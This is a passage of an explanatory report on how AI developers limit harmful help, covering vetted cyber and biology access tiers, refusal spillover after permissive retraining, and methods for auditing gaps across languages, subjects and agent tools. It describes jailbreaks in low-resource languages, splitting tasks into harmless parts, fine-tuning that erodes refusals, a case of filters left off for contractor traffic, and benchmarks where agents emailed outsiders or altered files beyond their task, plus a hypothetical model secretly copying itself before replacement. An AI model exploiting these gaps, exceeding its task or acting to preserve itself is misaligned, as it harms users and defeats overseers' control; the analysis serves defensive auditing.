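In June, Anthropic had faced a similar choice and released Fable with a very wide filter. It could block nearly all of biology because most of its users don't need it. A filter that wide in cybersecurity would block much of ordinary programming, one of the main uses of these models. Widening the filter also does little against a disguised request that the classifier scores as clearly harmless. Amodei's quoted remarks don't identify the domain where the classifiers fell short, but in either domain Anthropic would need a classifier that better separates harmful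 requests from harmless ones, and lowering the existing classifier's threshold wouldn't achieve that.

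## Relaxing refusal in one domain for vetted users

A classifier can't determine whether a user has permission to attack a server, so developers also vet users and relax refusal in one domain for those who pass. The model should still refuse harmful requests in other domains.

A developer can lift the domain's filter for approved accounts without changing the model's weights, as Anthropic does with its Claude Mythos models. OpenAI has gone further by also training more permissive variants, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Unlike lifting a filter, retraining can change how the model itself responds in other domains, and it often did in tests on two small models.

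### The same model with fewer filters

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026 alongside Fable 5, uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic first gave it, without the cybersecurity filters, to the security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April. For biologists it planned the opposite arrangement, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. The cybersecurity filters should still block a biologist's request to hack a DNA synthesiser.

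By the next version, Anthropic had set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists access to Mythos 5.1. This model is identical to Fable 5.1 except that its biology safeguards are designed for professional research. All other safeguards remain in place. The programme loosens the biology filter, while the June plan was to remove it. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it announced Mythos 5.1. At that point, only a set of US organisations could use the model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their biosafety and security controls.

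Lifting a filter doesn't remove the refusals the model learned in training. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. These refusals give some protection against an approved user who turns out to be malicious, but they can also hinder legitimate work.

### Three tiers of cyber access

Anthropic's arrangements for cybersecurity are more detailed. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that the new levels merge Project Glasswing with an older, single-level programme. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the models included.

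| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Most users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |

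Every tier still forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns approved users that the model or its classifiers may block some permitted work.

The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's red team, which attacks the company's own systems, must provide evidence of its work, such as security certifications or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

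By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that tests its clients' systems has to apply for that separately. Within an approved company, an administrator gives access to particular roles or workspaces, and everyone else keeps the ordinary filters. This is easy with a filter because all users share the same model weights.

Anyone who steals an approved account gets the same access as its owner, so Anthropic also sets rules for account security. Applicants for Defense Access must use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need a phishing-resistant login method, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Anthropic also keeps participants' data to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations.

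### What vetting changes

A filter should block a request when the request's probability $p$ of being harmful exceeds $C/(C+H)$, where $C$ is the loss from a mistaken block and $H$ is the harm that a correct block prevents. Vetting users lowers $p$, which helps explain why there are several tiers.

Suppose 100,000 people each ask for help with a penetration test, and 1,000 of them are criminals. If a check passes 90% of the honest people and 1% of the criminals, 89,100 honest people and 10 criminals get through. The chance that a request is harmful falls from 1 in 100 for the public to about 1 in 8,900 for vetted users. If $H$ is 1,000 times $C$, the cutoff is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer should block these requests from the public and answer them for vetted users.

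For an attack on a power grid, $H$ might be 10,000 times $C$, which puts the cutoff at about 1 in 10,000. After the same check, $p$ is still above that cutoff, so the developer should block the request. A stricter check could bring $p$ below the cutoff, which is a reason to have a separate tier for critical systems. Honest users never need help with extortion, so $C$ and the cutoff are both close to zero, and extortion stays forbidden in every tier.

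Strict checks also exclude honest people. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent reference or report. An independent researcher can't get it at all. In the example, 9,900 honest people fail the check and remain subject to the ordinary filters.

### Giving users the results but not the model

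Users can benefit from the model's skills in a restricted domain without being able to send it requests of their own. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model toward harm. From 21 August, business customers could therefore use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and lists vulnerabilities, each with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. If the customer then works on the fix interactively, the product uses whichever models the customer already has.

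Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. A user of such a product might receive a patch but couldn't ask for an exploit. This suits a hospital that wants safer software, but not a penetration tester who needs the exploit. An attacker could also use a list of unpatched flaws, so the product still has to control whose code it scans and who sees the results.

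### A model trained to refuse less

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It verified individuals' identities automatically and made separate arrangements with organisations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI later expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive security work. The model refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI may restrict its use by customers whose data the company doesn't retain, because it can see less of what they are doing.

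By May 2026, OpenAI was using both methods together. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals triggered by classifiers, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. At this level, safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate variant for authorised red teaming and penetration testing.

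OpenAI's examples show how the levels differ. When prompted to write a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability, the public version refused and the version for vetted defenders wrote it. When prompted to test the exploit against a live website, the version for vetted defenders declined and offered defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack workflow and tried it on a deliberately vulnerable local server. The second prompt did not identify the website's owner. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI relies mainly on vetting, monitoring and an agreed scope of use to prevent crime.

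OpenAI says that this first preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and won't beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test, so its main benefit to users is fewer refusals. Lifting filters alone can't prevent refusals by the model itself. But the announcement includes no refusal rates for biology or any other domain, so it doesn't show whether the retraining affected only cybersecurity.

### Does the retraining stay in its domain?

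Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They tried to remove refusal from one domain at a time in two open chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each have about 7 billion weights. They then measured refusal in seven domains.

The training objective makes the model's own refusals in the chosen domain less likely. It resembles DPO with the refusal as the rejected answer and no preferred answer, so the model never trains on an example of harmful help. The loss levels off once a refusal has become much less likely than in a frozen copy of the original model, which should limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

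One run targeted cybersecurity and the other targeted "safety", the researchers' term for prompts about physical safety, such as whether to put a fork in a wall socket. They drew these prompts from several broad benchmarks. The table gives the scores before and after each run. Higher scores are safer in every row except the last.

| Score (%) | Mistral, original | Mistral, cyber relaxed | Mistral, safety relaxed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cyber relaxed | Qwen, safety relaxed |
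|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35 | 24.6 | 7 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47 | 10.5 |

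Relaxing refusal in cybersecurity worked in both models. In Mistral, it also cut refusals of safety prompts by 30 percentage points, while the other domains changed by about 6 points or less. In Qwen, refusals of safety prompts fell by only 7 points, and the largest drop outside cybersecurity was about 10 points, on sensitive content.

Relaxing safety refusals had much wider effects. Mistral's cyber refusals fell from 67% to 10%, almost as low as when the researchers targeted them directly. This side effect was proportionally larger than the intended drop in safety refusals, from 94% to 36.6%.

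The bias score measures how a model answers loaded questions about ambiguous stories, such as which of two people of different religions probably planted a bomb. A good answer says there isn't enough information to tell, and a judge model marks whether each answer is biased. Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% therefore means that it gave many more biased answers, not just that it declined less often.

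As with CAST, a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem, because neither run lowered MMLU scores by more than about 1 point. Relaxing refusal in cybersecurity had little effect on how often the models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Mistral refused slightly more of them than before, and Qwen slightly fewer. But these prompts cover many subjects, so security professionals might still have had fewer false refusals in their own work.

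Mushtaq and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that comply with requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on cybersecurity reduced safety refusals to 75% in Mistral and 83% in Qwen. It caused less spillover than their method in Mistral but more in Qwen, so the problem isn't limited to one training objective.

The two Qwen runs are harder to compare with each other because the researchers retrained all of Qwen's weights for the cybersecurity run. They first tried a LoRA adapter, but it didn't remove Qwen's safety refusals, and the model began to express some of them as computer code. When asked whether to walk off the side of a building, it wrote a small function that returned "False". Retraining all the weights may account for part of the wider spillover. Both Mistral runs used adapters, so they give a cleaner comparison between the two domains.

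### Restoring the other domains

A developer can try to prevent spillover into other domains by showing the model examples of what it should still refuse. After seeing the results of a run that relaxed safety, Mushtaq and colleagues repeated it with added refusals from the other domains, in equal proportions, and some ordinary questions with answers.

| Score (%) | Original | Safety relaxed | Safety relaxed, with added examples |
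|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral, privacy | 28 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Qwen, bias | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 100 | 71 | 83 |

Mistral regained all of its cyber refusals but only 17 of the 57 points it had lost on bias. Qwen regained about half of its lost cyber refusals and a fifth of its lost bias score. The paper's abstract overstates these results when it says that the added examples can "largely, if not fully" restore the other domains.

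The claim fits ordinary fine-tuning better. With the added examples, that method raised Mistral's bias score from 45% back to 96%, and Qwen's from 34.5% to 85%. But Qwen then scored 63.0% on MMLU, compared with 71.7% for the original model. Mistral's cyber refusals rose to 99%, above the 67% it started with, so the examples had made it stricter in a domain where its behavior was supposed to stay the same.

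These are the best results from several mixtures of examples, so a developer who picks one mixture in advance may do worse. The researchers tried the repair only after relaxing safety, so they didn't test whether safety examples would undo the 30-point loss from relaxing cybersecurity, which is the case that matters most for a programme like OpenAI's.

### Why some domains are affected more

Mushtaq and colleagues suspected that spillover depends on how much two domains overlap inside the original model. For each domain, they recorded the activations at the last token of 200 prompts and found the direction along which the activations varied most. They used layer 5 because earlier work suggested that the early-middle layers begin to determine whether a model refuses. They then measured the cosine similarity between the cyber direction and the activations for prompts from each of the other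 domains, and did the same with the safety direction.

In Mistral, the cyber direction was most similar to the safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other domain. Spillover followed the same pattern. Relaxing refusal in cybersecurity mostly affected safety, and relaxing it in safety affected nearly every other domain. If this pattern holds more generally, a developer could measure the overlap before retraining and collect the most examples from the domains at greatest risk of spillover.

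So far this pattern has been reported for two interventions, in one model at one layer. The overlap may also reflect the choice of prompts more than how the model represents harm. The safety prompts came from general benchmarks with many kinds of request, and that variety alone might make them resemble every other domain. To test the explanation, researchers would need to predict the spillover for many more domains before training.

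It does fit the evidence that refusals of different harms share much of one mechanism. To see the consequences in the toy model of refusal training, let $b$ now mark cyber requests instead of biology, and start with the version that refuses dangerous requests in every subject, where $w_d = 1$, $w_b = 0$ and $c = 0$.

To make the model answer dangerous cyber requests, training must bring their score down to 0. The smallest change that does this lowers all three numbers by 1/3. Dangerous requests on other subjects then score 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3, instead of 1, so the model loses most of its protection against them even though no training example mentioned them. If the developer adds examples that hold their score at 1, the smallest change lowers only $w_b$, by 1. This change is three times as large, measured by the sum of squares as before. The added examples restore all the lost protection in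 the toy model, but they restored only part of it in the real models.

### How this compares with emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code. Mushtaq and colleagues recount that later researchers found similar effects after training models on narrow sets of medical or legal advice.

Mushtaq and colleagues also call their result emergent misalignment. In both cases, a narrow change spreads to subjects outside the training data. But Betley's model learned from harmful examples, whereas Mushtaq's models learned only to stop refusing, so harmful examples aren't necessary for this kind of spread. The behavior that spreads may also differ. A model that answers more dangerous requests has become less cautious, which is not the same as volunteering malicious advice to someone who asked for nothing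 harmful. Of the seven scores, bias is the closest to emergent misalignment, because the model gives a bad answer when it could have given a fair one.

The loss of caution is by itself a problem for a developer of permissive models, but it is uncertain how large the problem is in a large commercial model. The two models here are far smaller than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI may have trained its variants on much more varied data. Spillover on this scale isn't inevitable, since a July 2026 study of open models reports removing refusal in one domain while largely preserving it in others.

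Suppose the company behind the two-domain assistant wants to offer a security firm a version that helps with authorised attacks. If lifting the cyber filter is enough, the company doesn't need to retrain the model and avoids this risk. If the model's own refusals still block too much work and the company retrains it, the company can keep the biology filter running. The filter would then catch many of the dangerous biology requests that the retrained model had stopped refusing, but it would not help with biased answers or with domains that have no filter.

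## Testing for gaps outside the covered domains

The developer of the two-domain assistant already needs test prompts from outside biology and cybersecurity to measure spillover. A full audit of selective protection also needs biology and cybersecurity prompts in conditions that the safety training left out, such as another language or tasks where the model uses tools.

Before testing, the developer should write down what the assistant ought to do in each case. The assistant should refuse requests for ransomware in every language, so one working answer in Hausa, a West African language, counts as a failure. If the developer deliberately left a subject unrestricted, an answer is the intended result. The developer may never have decided how the assistant should handle many other subjects, such as designing a system to track political activists. For those, the test at least shows how the assistant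 behaves by default.

### Why refusal covers less ground than ability

Pretraining teaches a model a huge range of subjects, languages and formats. Safety fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, mostly in English, so the model may be able to do a harmful task in a setting where it never learned to refuse it. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation because the model's abilities generalise to more settings than its refusals do.

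A model gives real help with a harmful task only if it complies and its answer is good enough to use. Here is how the two might combine in an imaginary model:

| Language | Harmful requests refused | Answers good enough to use | Requests that get usable help |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 90% | 4.5% |
| A language with some training text | 40% | 70% | 42% |
| A language with very little training text | 10% | 10% | 9% |

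The model refuses least in the third language but does the most damage in the second, where it is already competent. If a new version still refuses only 10% of requests in the third language but gives usable answers to 60% of the rest, the share of all requests that get a usable answer rises from 9% to 54%. An audit can go out of date because the model has become more capable, even if its refusal rate hasn't changed.

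### Differences between subjects

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters on seven subjects. Each subject had 20 scenarios, and each scenario had one prompt requesting an analysis of a harm and another requesting help in committing it. Each model answered every prompt three times. A judge model scored the harmful guidance in each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as compliance.

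Gemma 3 27B complied with 8% of the requests about human trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance (about 5 and 56 of the 60 replies on each subject), a gap of 85 percentage points. Bugaud's headline figure of 71 points is the gap between averages over all five models, which were 14.7% for trafficking and 85.7% for surveillance. Gemma 3's average over the seven subjects was 44%, far from its rates for both trafficking and surveillance.

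The table gives the averages for every subject. The middle column counts only replies that scored 4 or 5, and the last column comes from a repeat of the test on five commercial models.

| Subject | Open models, compliance | Open models, score of 4 or 5 | Commercial models, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
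| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Labour abuse | 49.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 56.7% | 9.4% |

In 79% of the combinations of model and surveillance scenario, the model recognised the harm when analysing it but still gave guidance when the other prompt asked for help, so ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the high figures. For trafficking, the model did both in 4% of combinations.

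Bugaud tested the commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. The tool adds its own instructions and possibly filters, so the results in the last column are for the models within that product rather than the models alone. Compliance was much lower than in the open models, with Opus 4.7 averaging 0.2%, but it was again highest for science fraud and surveillance. The 3.7% for environmental crime comes entirely from GPT-5.2, which had so few usable replies there that its true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 44%.

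The direction of these differences is convincing, but their size depends on several choices. Bugaud picked subjects that differ in how firmly US criminal law covers them, which probably makes the gap larger than a random choice would. Prompts in the permissive subjects also tended to differ in style from those in the strict ones, and each scenario had only one wording, so some of the gap may come from phrasing. Gemma 3 was the main judge and also one of the models tested. Llama 3.3, the second judge, agreed with it about compliance on 95% of 140 replies, but no human checked either model's judgments.

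In the science fraud domain, the judge counted 69.7% of replies as compliance and 43.7% as strong refusals. These add up to 113%, so at least 13% of replies apparently did both. An auditor who counts only refusals would miss that those replies also complied.

The subject explained 36% of the variation in Bugaud's results, and the choice of model 15%. Differences between scenarios within a subject explained another 26%. Within labour abuse, the models complied with none of the requests about exploiting migrants and with 84.4% of those about monitoring workers. The 84.4% would fit 38 of 45 replies, with the 45 coming from just three scenarios, so the exact figure is imprecise. Still, a developer who tests "biology" as one block could miss a similar split, for example between viruses and toxins.

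### Differences between targets

Protection can also depend on whom a request would harm. Brito and colleagues, whose retraining experiment appears earlier, built the MiJaBench benchmark to measure this for hate speech. It has 43,961 jailbreak prompts in English and Portuguese about 16 minority groups, with about 2,000 per group in each language. They used the same four attack types and 21 kinds of story setting for every group so that no group would face harder attacks than another.

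The prompts were run on 14 models, including several sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The share of attacks that a single model withstood differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups. Larger models withstood more attacks on average but had wider gaps between groups. A benchmark that combines all of these prompts under "hate speech" would show the higher average but not the wider gaps.

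With 2,000 prompts per group, sampling error is about 2 points either way, far too small to explain a 42-point gap. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Brito and colleagues built each group's prompts from real or realistic hateful texts about that group, and these texts differ in more than the group's name. If the texts about one group are blunter, a model may recognise them more easily.

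An auditor can avoid this by changing only the target named in the prompt. For the two-domain assistant, the auditor could send the same request to break into a network, naming a bank, then a school, then a small charity.

### Differences between languages

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English doesn't transfer reliably to languages with little training text. In the best-known early result, from Yong and colleagues in 2023, 79% of attacks in such languages succeeded against GPT-4, compared with fewer than 15% in widely used ones. Current models may do much better than GPT-4, but the review describes the same pattern in more recent work, including a 2026 test of 12 Indian languages in which protection was weaker in languages with less available text.

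In the same test, the models refused more often when the prompts demanded answers in JSON, a structured data format, but they did not become harder to jailbreak. An auditor who looked only at the refusal rate would again have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Translating an English test set into other languages is an easy way to start, but it misses local harms. The review cites a model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe, a failure that English tests are unlikely to cover. Meaning can also change in translation. Brito and colleagues took their Portuguese material from Portuguese sources because some racial insults in American English are not offensive once translated. An auditor therefore needs at least some prompts from native speakers who know what people might misuse locally.

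External filters can have the same weakness as the model. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a filter trained on nine Southeast Asian languages, which improved the defence success rate by 48% over Llama Guard. A developer who relies on an English-centred biology filter should test it by itself in each language. Otherwise, a cautious main model can hide the filter's failures until someone retrains or replaces that model.

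### Chat tests and agents

An agent is a language model inside software, often called a scaffold, that feeds it information and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about described situations are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that is due for replacement. In a questionnaire, the model would read a plain statement that it could secretly copy itself, then answer whether it would. An agent in that position would see lunch plans, chat messages, a fire-safety document and an email mentioning tomorrow's upgrade, and would have to work out that the email matters. It could also act by running commands or sending messages, whereas a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers. They expect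 further differences in how an agent interacts with its surroundings and in the model's internal processing, but they call their case preliminary and treat the question as open.

Their argument applies to some refusals more than others. When a chat model writes ransomware code on request, the harm is in the text, so the test measures it directly. But an agent with access to a company's network can do harm through its actions there, which a refusal in chat only predicts.

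*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) shows how much agent behaviour a refusal test would miss. Twelve models had to summarise and log confidential company documents in 128 scenarios across 16 industries. In half of the scenarios, the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as sales of expired medicine. The models had tools to send email and to export, change or delete files. A run counted as misaligned if the model used the file tools in ways its task didn't allow or emailed outsiders, such as regulators or journalists.

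Four open models with safety training did this in 43% to 48% of runs, and GPT-5-mini in 0.3%. Some people would approve of an agent that reports sales of expired medicine to a regulator, so these figures aren't failure rates in the usual sense. But the behavior is a problem for a company that deployed the agent to write log entries and didn't know it might do anything else.

Keluskar and colleagues also tested uncensored versions of the four open models, with refusal weakened. In the scenarios with wrongdoing, the rate fell from 57.8% to 30.9% for Gemma but rose from 61.6% to 86.3% for Llama, so it would be unwise to predict an agent's behaviour from its refusal rate in chat. The developer has to run the agent with its real tools, in a copy of the real environment where mistakes do no damage.

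A set of single prompts, however large, can't show whether a user can get help with a harmful task by splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Some test cases should therefore run over many turns, and the judge should score everything the user has obtained by the end.

### After a customer fine-tunes the model

An audit describes only the model that was tested, and later fine-tuning can weaken that model's refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support, data unrelated to harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, a broad set of harmful prompts, the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits.

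Refusals fell most when the messages still contained customers' personal information. Models trained on those messages also leaked personal details, sometimes in reply to philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the customer and agent roles in the training data reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals.

The starting rate of 42.6% was already low, and a larger or better-protected model might lose less. But anyone who turns the two-domain assistant into a booking agent should repeat the biology and cyber tests afterwards, even though bookings involve neither. They should also repeat the tests after adding a language, since Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that this can weaken refusals too.

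### Traffic that never reached the filter

A filter that passes every test still gives no protection on traffic that doesn't go through it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large case of this. Constantin explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

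The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so the people who normally review those exchanges never received them. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often with checks too weak to stop even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concluded that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

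Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), people checked those 62 by hand and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

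Testing the model or the classifier would not have found this gap, because neither was faulty. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't identify it either, because it left out the contractor platforms. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying part is the likelihood of similar mistakes elsewhere.

A developer can look for such mistakes by listing every route to the model, including internal tools, contractor platforms and partners' products. The developer then regularly tests each route with a prompt that the filter must catch, and checks that the prompt is both blocked and logged. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends using such test prompts and keeping the log independent of the switch that controls blocking.

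### Building the audit grid

The remaining tests can be arranged in a grid by subject, language and format. For the two-domain assistant, the subjects should include biology and cyber, each split into narrower topics, and a range of others such as fraud, surveillance and medical advice. The formats should include ordinary chat, long conversations and tool use. Each cell needs both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them on the same topic.

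A small part of such a grid might look like this, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the share of look-alikes refused.

| | English chat | Hausa chat | English, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 1% / 6% | 12% / 9% | 4% / 5% |
| Offensive cyber | 2% / 8% | 9% / 11% | 22% / 3% |

The harmless look-alikes help explain each failure. With tools, the assistant answers more harmful cyber requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, so it has become more permissive overall. In Hausa, it answers more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones, which suggests that it is worse at telling the two apart. Stricter refusal might fix the first problem, but in Hausa it would block even more harmless questions.

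The average failure rate over the six cells is 8.3%. If the two English chat cells each receive 47% of the traffic and the other four cells each receive 1.5%, the average weighted by traffic is 2.1%. Both averages are correct, but a security team couldn't tell from either one that its agent fails 22% of the time. The developer should therefore publish the worst cell beside the average. Bugaud similarly proposes that a model's documentation give compliance rates and confidence intervals for each subject instead of a single safety score.

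The worst cell's failure rate can be partly due to chance. Suppose a grid has 60 cells with 20 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 5% in every cell. On average, about one cell will still show a rate of 20% or more. The developer should retest the worst cells with new prompts before publishing their rates or trying to fix them.

### How many prompts each cell needs

If the true failure rate in a cell is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the auditor finds the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

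$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails on none of 300 harmful prompts in a subject, the upper limit on its failure rate there is about 1%. Reaching that limit in each of 20 subjects takes 6,000 prompts, and testing additional languages or formats takes more. If the auditor instead spreads 300 prompts over the 20 subjects, each gets 15, and the upper limit for a subject with no failures is about 18%.

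A single failure in 300 prompts raises the limit to about 1.6%. The 95% confidence applies to each subject separately, so to be 95% confident that all 20 limits hold at once, the auditor needs about 600 prompts per subject, or 12,000 in total.

The prompts have to differ in substance. In Bugaud's tests, Llama 3.3 gave 60 replies to requests about environmental crime and complied in none of them. If those were 60 independent tests, the upper limit on its compliance rate would be about 5%. But they were three replies to each of 20 prompts, and if repeated replies add no information, the limit is about 14%. Paraphrases of one request cause the same problem.

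A full grid of twenty subjects, five languages and three formats has 300 cells. At 300 prompts per cell, it needs 90,000 harmful prompts and perhaps as many look-alikes. To reduce this number, an auditor can start with 30 harmful prompts per cell, or 9,000 in total. A cell with a true failure rate of 10% will then show at least one failure about 96% of the time. The auditor can use the remaining prompts on cells with failures and on those where a failure would do the most harm, such as dangerous biology in every language.

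Look-alikes need a different calculation because some over-refusal is normal and the aim is to estimate its rate. If the assistant refuses 10% of 300 look-alikes, the margin of error is about 3.4 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a serious problem in one cell, but too small to distinguish 10% from 12%.

Errors by the judge matter more when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, 300 prompts will produce about three false alarms, so a person should read every reply that the judge flags. Missed failures are harder to notice. If the judge overlooks a third of the harmful replies, a clean result on 300 prompts shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. People should also check a sample of the replies that passed.

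These limits apply to prompts like the ones in the test, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and can keep trying. If an assistant fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Red-teamers who can adapt to each refusal should therefore also test the most important cells and report how long they took to succeed.

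## Choosing between confined training, global training and layered filters

The company behind the two-domain assistant could train it to refuse only dangerous biology and offensive cyber requests, train it to refuse harmful requests on every subject, put filters around it, or combine these. The table compares six options. Cells marked "E" rest mainly on experiments, often on small open models, and cells marked "A" rest mainly on argument.

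| Option | Unforeseen subjects | Jailbreaks | Later fine-tuning | Release of the weights | Over-refusal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by domain | Some protection, if refusal spreads (E) | Weak with SFT alone (E) | Weak (A) | Weak (A) | Low with enough look-alikes (E) | Moderate: labelled data for each domain (A) |
| Limited weight updates | Depends on the training data, not on which weights change (E) | Strong in tests on small models (E) | Weak beyond a little harmful data (E) | Weak (A) | Varies with the weights chosen (E) | Low (E) |
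| Conditional steering | None outside the chosen topics (A) | Uncertain: can miss harm that emerges late (A) | Uncertain: the activations may shift (A) | None: users can leave it out (A) | Varies widely between models (E) | Low (E) |
| Global safety training | Moderate but very uneven (E) | Weak to moderate (E) | Weak (E) | Weak (E) | Moderate, depends on the data (E) | High, and again at each revision (A) |
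| Domain filters alone | None (A) | Probably strong in the covered domains (A) | Still work if the provider runs them (A) | None: users can switch them off (A) | Low overall, high near the boundary (E) | Little computing (E), much rule-writing and review (A) |
| Global training with filters | As for global training (A) | Strongest in the covered domains (E) | Filters remain, refusals weaken (A) | As for global training (A) | Higher than with either alone (A) | Highest (A) |

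The experiments used different models, attacks and judges, so any ranking within a column is a matter of judgement. Domain filters alone get an "A" for jailbreaks because the published tests used filters with models that already had safety training.

### What a second layer adds

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls the use of several safeguards together defence-in-depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It starts from the rule that, if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their separate failure rates.

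Suppose a model lets through 20% of attacks and its filter misses 5%. With independent failures, the share that gets past both is

$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

or 1%. If every attack that the filter misses also beats the model, 5% get past both, and the model's refusals add nothing to the filter. In a domain without a filter, 20% get through.

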